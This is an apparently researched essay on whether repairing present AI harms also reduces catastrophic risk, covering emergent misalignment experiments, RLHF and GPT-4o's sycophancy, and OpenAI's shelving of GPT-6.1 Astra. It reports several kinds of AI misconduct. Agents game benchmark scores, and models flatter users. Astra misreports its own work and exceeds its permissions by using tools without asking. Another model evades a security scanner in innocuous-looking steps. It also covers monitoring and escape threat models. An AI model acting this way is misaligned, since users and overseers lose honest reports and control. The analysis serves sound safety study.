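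A popular explanation for why models learn general badness so easily starts with the text they train on first. That text contains villains, swindlers, careful doctors and patient teachers, and a model can more easily predict what comes next if it keeps track of what sort of person is speaking. Such a model already has something like a set of characters, or personas, and a few thousand examples of sabotage may do no more than strengthen an existing one.

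Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested this on four models whose parameters anyone can download. They fine-tuned one copy of each on subtly harmful advice and another on good advice about the same subject, then gave both copies the same 44 prompts. A model's activations are the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to break these into many thousands of features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts, such as sarcasm. In the copies trained on harmful advice, features for manipulation, mockery and "uncensored" characters had become stronger, and features for refusal and the assistant role had become weaker.

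A difference like that might be a mere by-product, so they also intervened. If *h* is the list of activations at some layer of the model and *d* is the direction that belongs to a feature, they replaced *h* with

*h*′ = *h* + *αd*

where *α* sets the strength. In the largest model, adding a single feature to a copy that had seen only good advice made 62% of its answers misaligned, while harmful fine-tuning had never produced more than 35%. Adding features at random did almost nothing. Pushing in the opposite direction brought one misaligned model down to about 1%. This is good evidence that some features help to cause the behaviour, although only a fifth of the candidates the researchers had picked by hand had any such effect.

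Nadaf looked for the characters before any bad training. He had a model with 14 billion parameters read the same passages twice, once told that the speaker was reckless and once that the speaker was cautious, and recorded how the activations differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. When he blocked that pattern throughout a harmful fine-tuning run, broad misalignment fell from 27.7% of answers to none, whereas blocking a random pattern of the same size changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow bad behaviour, so the block had stopped the learning itself and not just its spread. The well-known control did not work in this model either. Copies trained on insecure code presented as teaching material gave misaligned answers slightly more often than copies trained on unexplained insecure code, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that apparent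 intention is what matters.

The idea that these models take on a single evil character is too simple. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, showed fine-tuned models descriptions of a well-behaved AI system and a misaligned one, and asked which they resembled. Models trained on risky financial advice chose the misaligned system nearly every time, while models trained on insecure code always chose the well-behaved one, even though they gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to 65% of the test questions. Asking a model about its own character is therefore a poor way to detect this fault.

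Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the persona account outright. They measured how close 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations lay to the average of the bad training examples in the original model's activations. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm (−1 would be a perfect ordering). When they told a model to play an evil character, its answers showed no such pattern. The same bad material did about half as much damage on average when the training examples looked like code instead of advice. Soligo and colleagues had found an internal direction common to several misaligned models, but it did not carry over to all training data. Removing the insecure-code version of that direction from a model with bad medical training made the model worse.

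The persona account explains why training on insecure code can change a model's answers about marriage or medicine, and the interventions on features are hard to explain away. But Li and colleagues make the stronger case about how far the fault spreads. It is strongest on prompts similar to the examples that caused it, which matters a great deal for repairs.

### What the finding lends to the continuity claim

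The argument for continuity is that if a small fault in training can lead a model to deceive people or advise them to kill, a developer who is careful about small faults also guards against large ones. For example, a company might remove insecure code from its training data only because its customers keep getting hacked, and thereby remove a source of much worse behaviour that it hadn't considered.

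This is a stronger argument than the one from the hospital algorithm, where the present failure and the feared one shared only an abstract cause. Here the small fault and the large one occur in the same model, and researchers can produce the second by introducing the first. In *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, fine-tuning on cheating that did minor harm also raised the rate of successful cheating from 28% to 78% on tasks where cheating did serious harm. The tasks were artificial and all built alike, so some of that spread is unsurprising.

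The continuity claim also requires good behaviour to spread, and there is some evidence that it does. Betley and colleagues cite work in which a fairly small number of harmless examples, even from a single unrelated subject, greatly reduced misalignment.

Still, researchers put all of these faults in on purpose and in large amounts, while a real company's training data contains some insecure code among a great deal of ordinary material. In one set of experiments that Betley and colleagues describe, broad misalignment appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Most of the harmful data also came from other language models. Vetter and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on web pages that people had written about villains and domination did not reliably cause misalignment, although fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a model had produced from the same pages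 did. Nobody has shown that a fault people meet in ordinary use, such as a chatbot's flattery, spreads in the same way.

The large faults in these experiments are also a long way from catastrophe. A model that recommends a hitman has only produced text. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and without a goal, and they warn that their tests may not predict a model's ability to do harm in practice. A takeover would require a system that steadily pursues an aim and protects it from interference. These models gave vicious answers about one time in five, with no plan connecting them. That behaviour might be a step towards such a system, or it might be a separate problem. We cannot tell which from these experiments, because the models had nothing to take over and no means of doing it.

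### Three repairs

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies for this kind of misalignment that companies already use or could use. All three worked on the usual questions, but much of the misalignment came back when the researchers made the questions look a little more like the bad training data.

One remedy is to dilute the bad data with good. The researchers mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the mixture. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. They then asked the same questions but told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a piece of text in Python, a programming language. With only 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of the answers were misaligned. These were the familiar range of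 bad answers, on subjects the training had not covered, rather than programming mistakes. Some misalignment appeared under this instruction with as little as 5% insecure code, so the reassuring figure of 75% seems to hold only for questions that don't resemble the bad examples.

Another of their experiments shows that a harmless detail in a prompt can trigger misaligned answers. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, of which a fifth were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. The model then gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, compared with none when the user was bored on a road trip.

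The next remedy, training the model further on good examples after the bad ones, worked much better. After training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and gave them 0.41% of the time with the coding instruction. Before any repair, it had given misaligned answers about 65% of the time to questions with some coding context. The repair removed nearly all of the fault, so it did more than hide it. Yet at a rate of 0.41%, a million such requests would still produce 4,100 misaligned answers, and a test with a few hundred questions could easily miss the problem.

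The last remedy, inoculation prompting, uses the same idea as the teaching control. The developer adds a sentence to the bad training examples that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out when people use the model, hoping that the model will connect the behaviour with the sentence and not with its usual role. Dubiński and colleagues found that this suppressed misalignment when the model had no special instructions, but that some harmless instructions, including one to be a direct and honest assistant, could bring it back.

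One test used a small set of answers that fitted the biography of Adolf Hitler. Without inoculation, a model trained on them gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question had the same format as the training data. With inoculation, the rate was 1% or less in seven of ten training runs. When the researchers put the inoculating sentence back, the rate was close to 100%. An instruction with the opposite meaning, never to adopt unexpected characters, also led the model to call itself Hitler at a substantial rate, presumably because the wording was so similar.

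The teaching control, trained on insecure code that users had asked for, also gave some misaligned answers under this kind of test. GPT-4.1 behaved well on the standard questions but gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a remark about preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o with the same training, the rate was only 0.3%.

How much this matters for real products is uncertain. The experiments were small, and Anthropic, which uses inoculation in training its Claude models, has reported that it cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's result was better because its models learn from their own answers and reason in writing before they answer. When they imitated these conditions, each helped. In one test, the trained-in sentence brought out misalignment in 11.6% of answers when a model had learned from its own output,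 compared with 21.6% when it had learned from another model's. Adding written reasoning to the training data lowered the rate in a different model from 18.4% to 3.1%.

The same work at Anthropic also contains a less comforting result from a more realistic setting. Models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for succeeding at a task, and misalignment grew out of that cheating. Further training on conversations eliminated the misalignment in conversation, but up to 70% of it remained on tasks where the model acted as an agent. Companies increasingly sell their models as agents, so good behavior in conversation is the wrong thing to measure.

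In 2020, Critch and Krueger worried about techniques that create a false sense of security, and these repairs are now a laboratory example. Developers still have reason to repair the fault, because among the models Dubiński and colleagues tested, a repaired one was usually safer than an unrepaired one, even with a trigger present. The danger is that a company will see a clean test result and drop its other precautions.

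Better tests would help, but testers have to know what to look for. Li and colleagues' measure of distance suggests looking near the bad training data, which is easy when a researcher has planted that data but much harder when a few thousand bad examples have gone unnoticed among millions. Developers also can't easily remove the fault by editing the finished model. Nadaf tried three ways of editing the parameters after training, and the tendency survived all of them. Quick fixes also need checking. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples at first seemed to remove misalignment almost at once, largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. With the lengths evened out, the models could again switch between good and bad behaviour.

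Penalizing a model's written reasoning can also hide a fault. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run in which such pressure made a model mention cheating less often, with no sign that it cheated less.

### Faults that come with a score

The best evidence that repairs can carry over to stronger systems comes from Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used AI agents as researchers to work on ten failures, including flattery, social bias, privacy violations, deception and power seeking. They treat complaints about present products and the things people fear from a takeover as the same kind of engineering problem.

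For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tried them out on a small open model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt took around half an hour of training on a single chip. The agents could see one another's results and had up to 48 hours. They worked to raise a score based on three to five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. On each benchmark the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

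share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* numbers. This was a sensible choice because a method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and none on another would score zero overall, so the agents could not succeed by training for a single test. The researchers also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

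The agents made progress on all ten failures. Their leading methods also worked on a benchmark they had not seen, and the gains held when researchers applied the chosen methods to models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations of one, three or five turns, the treated models did better than the originals in almost every case. Twenty-eight people with experience in safety research also had up to eight hours each to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the people worked on. The comparison favored the agents, because they tried about 150 methods for each failure, while the people could not test and revise their ideas.

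In a further test, Chen and colleagues had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, prepare training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and with only 2,400 training examples, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures. The released version, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. When Christiano and Casper argued in 2022 about whether methods would transfer to more capable systems, neither had a test to cite. This result supports transfer, at least over the modest distance between two models of the same generation. Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which developers often use to make models more capable.

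The paper's title specifies that the failures are well characterized, which means people know what they look like and can measure them. The agents depend completely on that measurement to tell good methods from bad ones. When they worked to improve only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise. Some agents also tried to raise their scores without improving the model. A monitoring program caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of it involved only resubmitting the same model in the hope of a luckier score, and none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from a cheating attempt.

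Researchers cannot measure a failure that nobody has described. Before 2025 nobody had a benchmark for whether training on insecure code makes a model recommend murder, and the survey suggests that few experts would have thought to build one. The models that behaved well until someone mentioned fishing would have passed every test that did not mention it. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures first among the ways their approach could go wrong. They propose training a model to forecast the faults of the next generation of AI systems from those of earlier generations, which could work for faults that grow gradually. They also expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an agent has worked for days. Their system can try hundreds of ideas because each experiment takes half an hour, but experiments on these failures would be long and expensive, and a model's capabilities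 might improve faster than anyone could test its behaviour.

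## ChatGPT's training on human approval, from 2022 to 2026

Companies were correcting chatbots' behavior on a large scale years before anyone fine-tuned a model on insecure code. Their main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to give answers that people prefer. OpenAI used it to make its language models more helpful and less offensive, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT, which it had trained this way. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method, worked on it because he feared an AI takeover. RLHF is a good test of the continuity claim because its inventors had both the present harm and the later disaster in mind.

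### How a chatbot learns what people prefer

A language model trained only to predict text works poorly as an assistant. If a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool rug, it may reply with more questions about rugs, because one question follows another on many web pages.

To train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI first had contractors write good answers to thousands of prompts. It then fine-tuned GPT-3, its largest language model at the time, to imitate these answers. But writing answers is slow, and people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. So contractors also ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst.

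A second model, called the reward model, then learns to predict these judgments. It takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and produces a number, *r*(*x*, *y*). The developers convert the scores of two answers, *a* and *b*, into the probability that a person would prefer *a*:

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = 1 / (1 + exp[*r*(*x*, *b*) − *r*(*x*, *a*)])

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a three-point lead gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize −log P for the choices people made, which pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones.

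Reinforcement learning comes last. The chatbot answers a new prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the training software adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Nobody has to read these answers, so the chatbot can practise on far more of them than people could ever rank. The software tries to maximise the average of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* × *D*

Here *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the chatbot and the version that had only learned by imitation, and *β* sets the weight of this penalty. The reward model is reliable only for answers similar to the ones people ranked, so without the penalty the chatbot tends to drift towards strange text that scores highly but that no person would like.

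The developers want answers that are good for the user, but they measure which answers contractors prefer after a few minutes' reading, then train the chatbot on a reward model's predictions of those preferences. If contractors tend to prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the reward model learns that preference too, and reinforcement learning then makes the chatbot more confident.

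### A small model that people preferred

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported the results for InstructGPT in March 2022. The contractors preferred the answers of their smallest model, which had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the trained model was as large as GPT-3, the contractors preferred its answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. The small model had much less knowledge than GPT-3, but it had been trained to do what users asked.

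Some present-day harms also became rarer. When the answer had to come from a text the user supplied, the trained models made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. They also produced about a quarter less toxic text when told to be respectful. They did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

These models are all long obsolete, but the comparison helps explain why the method spread. A model with a hundredth of the parameters needs roughly a hundredth of the computing power to write each word, so a company could please its customers more at a small fraction of the cost. For the largest model, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had originally used to train GPT-3.

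### Did the remedy bring the danger closer?

Michael Nielsen, a physicist who writes about AI, argued in 2023 that practical alignment work of this kind speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems. He reasoned that training on human approval makes a chatbot pleasant to use and safe to build a business on, so customers pay for it, investors fund its maker, and governments see little reason to object. The company then spends the money on developing more capable systems, and any dangerous ones arrive sooner.

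Nielsen thought newspapers would still be giving AI only a few lines on their inside pages if ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew within a day in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages. He also compared alignment methods to the mechanisms that control when a nuclear bomb explodes. Nobody would build bombs that went off at random, so without those mechanisms there would be no threat of nuclear war.

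Nielsen saw this as a dilemma and did not tell researchers to stop. A person who expects superhuman AI to end in disaster can do practical alignment work, which speeds up the arrival of such systems, or refuse and give up what may be the only way of learning to build safe ones.

Christiano had answered a version of this objection in January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared. He had never thought RLHF would be enough. He expected it to fail when people could no longer judge a system's actions, or when a system behaved well until it was in a position to do irreversible damage. The methods he hoped would address these problems, such as having AI systems help people judge other AI systems, also depended on training with expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought such training was impractical, so he wanted to show that the simple version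 worked before anyone attempted the harder ones.

He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent, and had perhaps brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He called these wild guesses and gave several reasons for thinking the effect was small. He argued that imitation alone worked nearly as well for the products of the time, and that other people would have developed RLHF as it became more valuable. He also thought that later catching up would have made up for part of any delay, because if chatbots had stayed clumsy, people would have underestimated the models inside them and then rushed to catch up once they noticed their mistake.

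One reader objected that ChatGPT had just become a sensation and that RLHF was almost the only difference between it and GPT-3. The reader estimated ChatGPT's effect at about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that GPT-3 had improved a good deal since its release. He thought ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it held conversations and was easy to try, at a time when few people knew how good language models had become. He thought the public would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

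Later events fit both Nielsen's and Christiano's accounts of the mechanism. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by April 2025. In support of Nielsen's account, so many people would probably not have used a chatbot that insulted them or ignored their questions. In Christiano's account, users came for an easy conversation with a capable model, which imitation would have been enough to provide. The major developers all adopted RLHF, either because it was an obvious idea or because ChatGPT had shown them how well it sold. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how 2023 would have gone without RLHF.

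Nielsen and Christiano were also partly estimating different things. Nielsen meant practical alignment work as a whole, while Christiano's figure of a few days was for his own share. One person's share can be tiny even if the method had a large effect, because someone else would have done the same work a little later. A researcher choosing a job needs Christiano's kind of estimate, but Nielsen's is the relevant one for the continuity claim, which concerns what happens when society as a whole repairs present harms.

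Even a large acceleration would not show that the work did more harm than good, because it would have to be weighed against what researchers learned. Christiano expected most useful safety research to happen once systems were nearly dangerous and researchers could observe cheating and deception in them directly. That prediction has held up fairly well, as researchers now study both in commercial models. But they have not shown that they can prevent either one in systems much more capable than people, and Christiano's case for RLHF depended on its leading to methods that can.

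He also replied to people who feared that RLHF would hide problems and so keep anyone from fixing them properly. He thought they were too optimistic about what companies do when problems stay visible. He expected a company with an embarrassing chatbot to use another superficial fix, or to adopt RLHF a little later, rather than look for a deep solution.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

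People may prefer a model's answers because it is better behaved or just because it is cleverer. A company that reports a higher alignment score may therefore have made no progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how often this could happen. Several of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction in 2023.

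They started by measuring general capability. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve standard tests of things like mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense, and put all the tests on the same scale. Then they used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. If *B*ᵢⱼ is the score of model *i* on test *j* and *v*ⱼ is the weight the method gives to that test, then

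capability score of model *i* = Σⱼ *B*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on the others.

They then took a safety benchmark, ranked the models by their scores on it, and compared this ranking with the ranking by capability. Their measure was Spearman's correlation. For *m* models without ties, where *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks of model *i*, it equals

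1 − 6 Σ *dᵢ*² / [*m*(*m*² − 1)]

Two identical rankings have a correlation of 1, or 100%, and opposite rankings have a correlation of −100%. If two rankings of five models differ only in the order of the top two, the correlation is 90%.

Two of the benchmarks measured alignment with human preferences, which RLHF is meant to improve. In MT-Bench, a language model grades replies in 80 conversations in a way designed to match human taste. Its scores had a correlation of 78.7% with capability. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its scores had a correlation of 62.1% with capability. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so by this measure MT-Bench was as much a test of general capability as they were. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena scores also correlated with the computing power used in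 training, at 79.8% and 61.5% respectively.

Scores also rose with capability on several benchmarks that seem to have more to do with character. More capable models knew more about everyday moral norms and repeated fewer popular misconceptions. But they did not do better on tests of social bias or of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat whatever opinion the user prefers. They did worse on a test where safety meant not knowing things useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues found it hard to predict which benchmark scores would rise with capability, and recommended that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability.

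The 26 models dated from 2024 or earlier, and many came from the same few families, so they provide less evidence than 26 independent models would. A high correlation doesn't mean that the property is unimportant. If larger models do repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off. But safety research doesn't deserve credit for that benefit, because those users would have got it from a larger model without any safety research.

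For the continuity claim, this means that falling rates of present harm are weak evidence of falling catastrophic risk. Suppose a company trains a model with ten times as much computing power. The model makes fewer mistakes and people like it better, so complaints fall. The same increase in capability may also make it better at planning a cyberattack, so the danger of misuse could rise while present harm falls.

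A fairer test would compare equally capable models, or one model before and after a repair. Chen and colleagues made the second kind of comparison when their AI agents repaired a small model, so the improvements could not have come from switching to a larger one. Comparing this year's product with last year's to show safety progress does not rule out that explanation.

### The flattering update of April 2025

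One would expect training on human approval to produce sycophancy. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model single-mindedly pursues human approval, for example by exploiting quirks of its human evaluators to make its answers look better without improving them. Sycophancy became a problem for ChatGPT's users in April 2025.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT then used. The company began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about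 24 hours.

By then OpenAI's training used more than the ranked answers of 2022. After fine-tuning the model on good examples, the developers ran reinforcement learning with several rewards, weighted differently, for qualities such as whether an answer was correct, safe, and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could go wrong. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A candid answer gets 8 points from the main reward and 4 from the users' buttons, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. With the main reward alone, the candid answer wins 8 to 6. If the main reward counts for 70% of the total and the buttons for 30%, the candid answer scores 6.8 and the flattering one 6.9. Training will then favour flattery, although nobody asked for it and the main reward's scores haven't changed.

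OpenAI's early assessment was that the new reward and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update also included fresher data and changes to how ChatGPT remembers its users, and in some cases memory seemed to make the sycophancy worse. Each change had looked beneficial when the developers tested it separately. In its first statement, OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

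The faulty update passed nearly every check. It did well on OpenAI's standard tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, but none of the tests the company used to approve releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but their work was not yet part of the approval process. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and made-up facts, but mainly to track its progress.

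The company had also tested the new version on a small number of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The test users liked it, as people generally like flattery. A trial that measures approval cannot show that a model has become too good at winning approval, just as checking the hospital algorithm's cost predictions could not show that cost was the wrong thing to predict.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company's managers chose to rely on good metrics over these impressions, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

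OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability, made-up facts and personality, as reasons to stop a release, even when nobody could measure them precisely and even when trial users were happy. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its approval process, give more weight to expert testers' impressions, offer some updates to volunteers first, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. OpenAI acknowledged that it had not paid enough attention to how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use that has since led to lawsuits over users' deaths.

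Christiano's remark about superficial fixes describes the technical response quite well. OpenAI said it would revise how it used feedback to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better proxy than a click on a button, but it still measures approval. A very visible failure led the company to adjust its training on approval, but gave it no reason to look for an alternative to that training.

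The episode is also relevant to AI takeover, though less directly. It shows that training can produce a model that pleases its judges to the detriment of the people it is meant to serve, and that a large company can miss this despite its usual tests. But GPT-4o's flattery was so obvious that users complained within days, and OpenAI could undo the update within a day. A more capable system that had learned to mislead its judges would do equally well in tests without provoking complaints. The new rule about testers' impressions might help a little with such a system if it still seemed slightly off to someone.

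### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. It was due to appear in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming tool. It could complete long tasks without human help more reliably than OpenAI's earlier models. Zeff (2026) reported in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that researchers inside the company had objected after testing it. OpenAI confirmed the cancellation the same day.

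According to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also exceeded its permission by continuing tasks without asking and sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. The Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* quotes her as saying the model had improved in other ways, such as "model laziness".

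That detail suggests how fixing a present complaint could add to a larger danger. Users dislike an assistant that stops halfway to ask what to do next, so a developer can reward the model for finishing its tasks. But a model that has learned to finish no matter what may also be less likely to stop when it reaches the limit of what it is allowed to do. Jain did not say that one change had caused the other, so this is only a possibility.

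The cancellation is also relevant to Nielsen's argument. OpenAI had a more capable product almost ready to sell and withheld it because it was not well enough aligned. If OpenAI's alignment methods had been better, the model would have gone on sale in October. Better alignment therefore speeds up the release of capable systems, at least at a company that refuses to release badly aligned ones. The delay was short, though, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

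If the rules that OpenAI wrote after the flattery episode had stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, they would neatly confirm the institution-building version of the continuity claim. A rule written after a fairly mild but embarrassing present harm would have stopped, sixteen months later, a model that deceived its users and exceeded its authority. The decision to stop Astra does resemble what the rules described. OpenAI said in May 2025 that deception was one of the problems that could block a release, and its tests for deception had seldom done so before then. Managers overruled the testers who had doubts in 2025, but the researchers' concerns prevailed in 2026.

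But OpenAI's public statements do not show that the earlier rules led to the later decision. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published six weeks before the cancellation, OpenAI said it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It attributed this to an incident that summer involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers, and to recent preliminary evidence that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. The company did not mention flattery or the rules of 2025.

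That critical level comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a separate set of rules about model capabilities. A model at the "High" level may not go on sale until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model at the critical level needs safeguards even during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject. These rules deal with dangerous abilities, but Jain's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra concerned its behavior, so the cancellation looks more like the promises of 2025 than like the framework.

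The events of the summer are still the better documented explanation. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks and strengthened its alignment training and the thresholds that models had to meet. It held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August. After taking these steps, OpenAI would probably have objected to a deceptive model even if it had never had trouble with flattery. The rules of 2025 may have helped by getting staff used to the idea that behaviour can stop a release. Establishing that would require the internal records of the decision, or an earlier case in which OpenAI held back a model for its behaviour before the summer of 2026.

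OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides the company's precautions by stage. OpenAI contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely when its own staff use them, and protects against misuse and misalignment when it releases them to the public. The document also covers incident response and disclosure.

The middle stage matters because a shelved model stays on the company's computers. An AI system could try to escape human control without being on sale, and the developer's own network would be a useful place to start because it holds computing power and unreleased models. The 2025 approval rules covered only what users would receive. By 2026, OpenAI required its Astra models to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use them. Under the new system, OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity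 if a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot rule out a breach within 30 minutes. The company estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI adopted some of these precautions in response to failures inside the company. It describes a model, built to work for long periods, that got around a security scanner through a series of steps that could each look acceptable alone. The model's comments to the user and its written reasoning both included explicit statements that it was trying to avoid the scanner. OpenAI stopped using the model internally, turned such incidents into tests, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions instead of single ones.

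OpenAI had dealt with flattery in much the same way, by adding a test after the failure appeared. This can work well if the first failure is small enough to survive and visible enough to notice. OpenAI had the chance to write a test in both cases because the flattering model annoyed its users and the other model wrote down what it was doing.

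## AI-assisted cyberattacks: when the present harm is a small version of the feared one

Cyberattacks are the present harm that most resembles a feared catastrophe, and they produce hundreds of small, visible failures that defenders can learn from. A criminal who locks a clinic's files and a hostile state that shuts down a country's hospitals break into computers in much the same way. The attacks differ mainly in how many systems they reach and how much depends on those systems. When the attackers use AI, both are cases of misuse. By contrast, anyone who connects a flattering chatbot with an AI takeover has to explain how one could lead to the other. If the continuity claim fails for cyberattacks, it is unlikely to hold for other present harms.

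### The autumn of 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described the change in November in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. The agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers were combining AI models with software that security professionals had designed to test defences. Some used cheap open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and others bought access to commercial models from illegal resellers. Someone reportedly used the most popular of these testing programs to hack the European Commission in October.

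Compared with human attackers, the AI agents worked faster, searched more thoroughly, learned from failure at once and cost little to run in large numbers. But none of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. An agent might find in minutes a digital key that had gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC concluded that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Good practice mostly means routine work, such as installing updates promptly and closing unused accounts.

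This case supports the continuity claim more directly than any of the earlier ones. A hospital that installs an update to keep out petty criminals also keeps out a hostile state that relies on the same flaw, so the argument doesn't depend on a resemblance between two kinds of failure.

The finding is limited because the NCSC could describe only attacks that somebody had noticed. The agents made so much noise on a network that defenders could easily detect them, but the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. An attacker who quietly used an unknown flaw would be less likely to appear in its sample.

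Japan's Personal Information Protection Commission has published more detailed figures in *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* ("Recent trends in leaks of personal data through unauthorised access"). They cover the breaches that companies reported to the regulator from April 2026.

| Period in 2026 | Breaches reported | Those affecting more than a million people |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 0 |
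| June | 185 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 22 |

Companies reported about 10 breaches a day in September and 52 a day in early October. Very large breaches rose from 1.5% of reports between April and September to 2.7% in October. They therefore increased at least as fast as small ones, as one would expect if both had the same causes.

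These numbers are preliminary, however. When a company hires a contractor to handle its data, both may report the same incident, and the number of people affected was still unknown for 197 of the October reports. The regulator did not mention AI, but Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), which reported the figures, says many of the breaches were thought to involve it. It also says the total of 2,094 reports in six and a half months far exceeded the 1,256 for the whole of the previous financial year.

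The American warning came on 5 December, in the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026). The FBI reported that AI-assisted campaigns had targeted organisations around the world since at least October, in government, law enforcement and several sectors of critical infrastructure. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) explains that the FBI wrote "super intelligence" because a presidential order requires American agencies to use that term for artificial intelligence. The FBI named no victims and announced no arrests, so outsiders cannot tell how much damage the attackers did.

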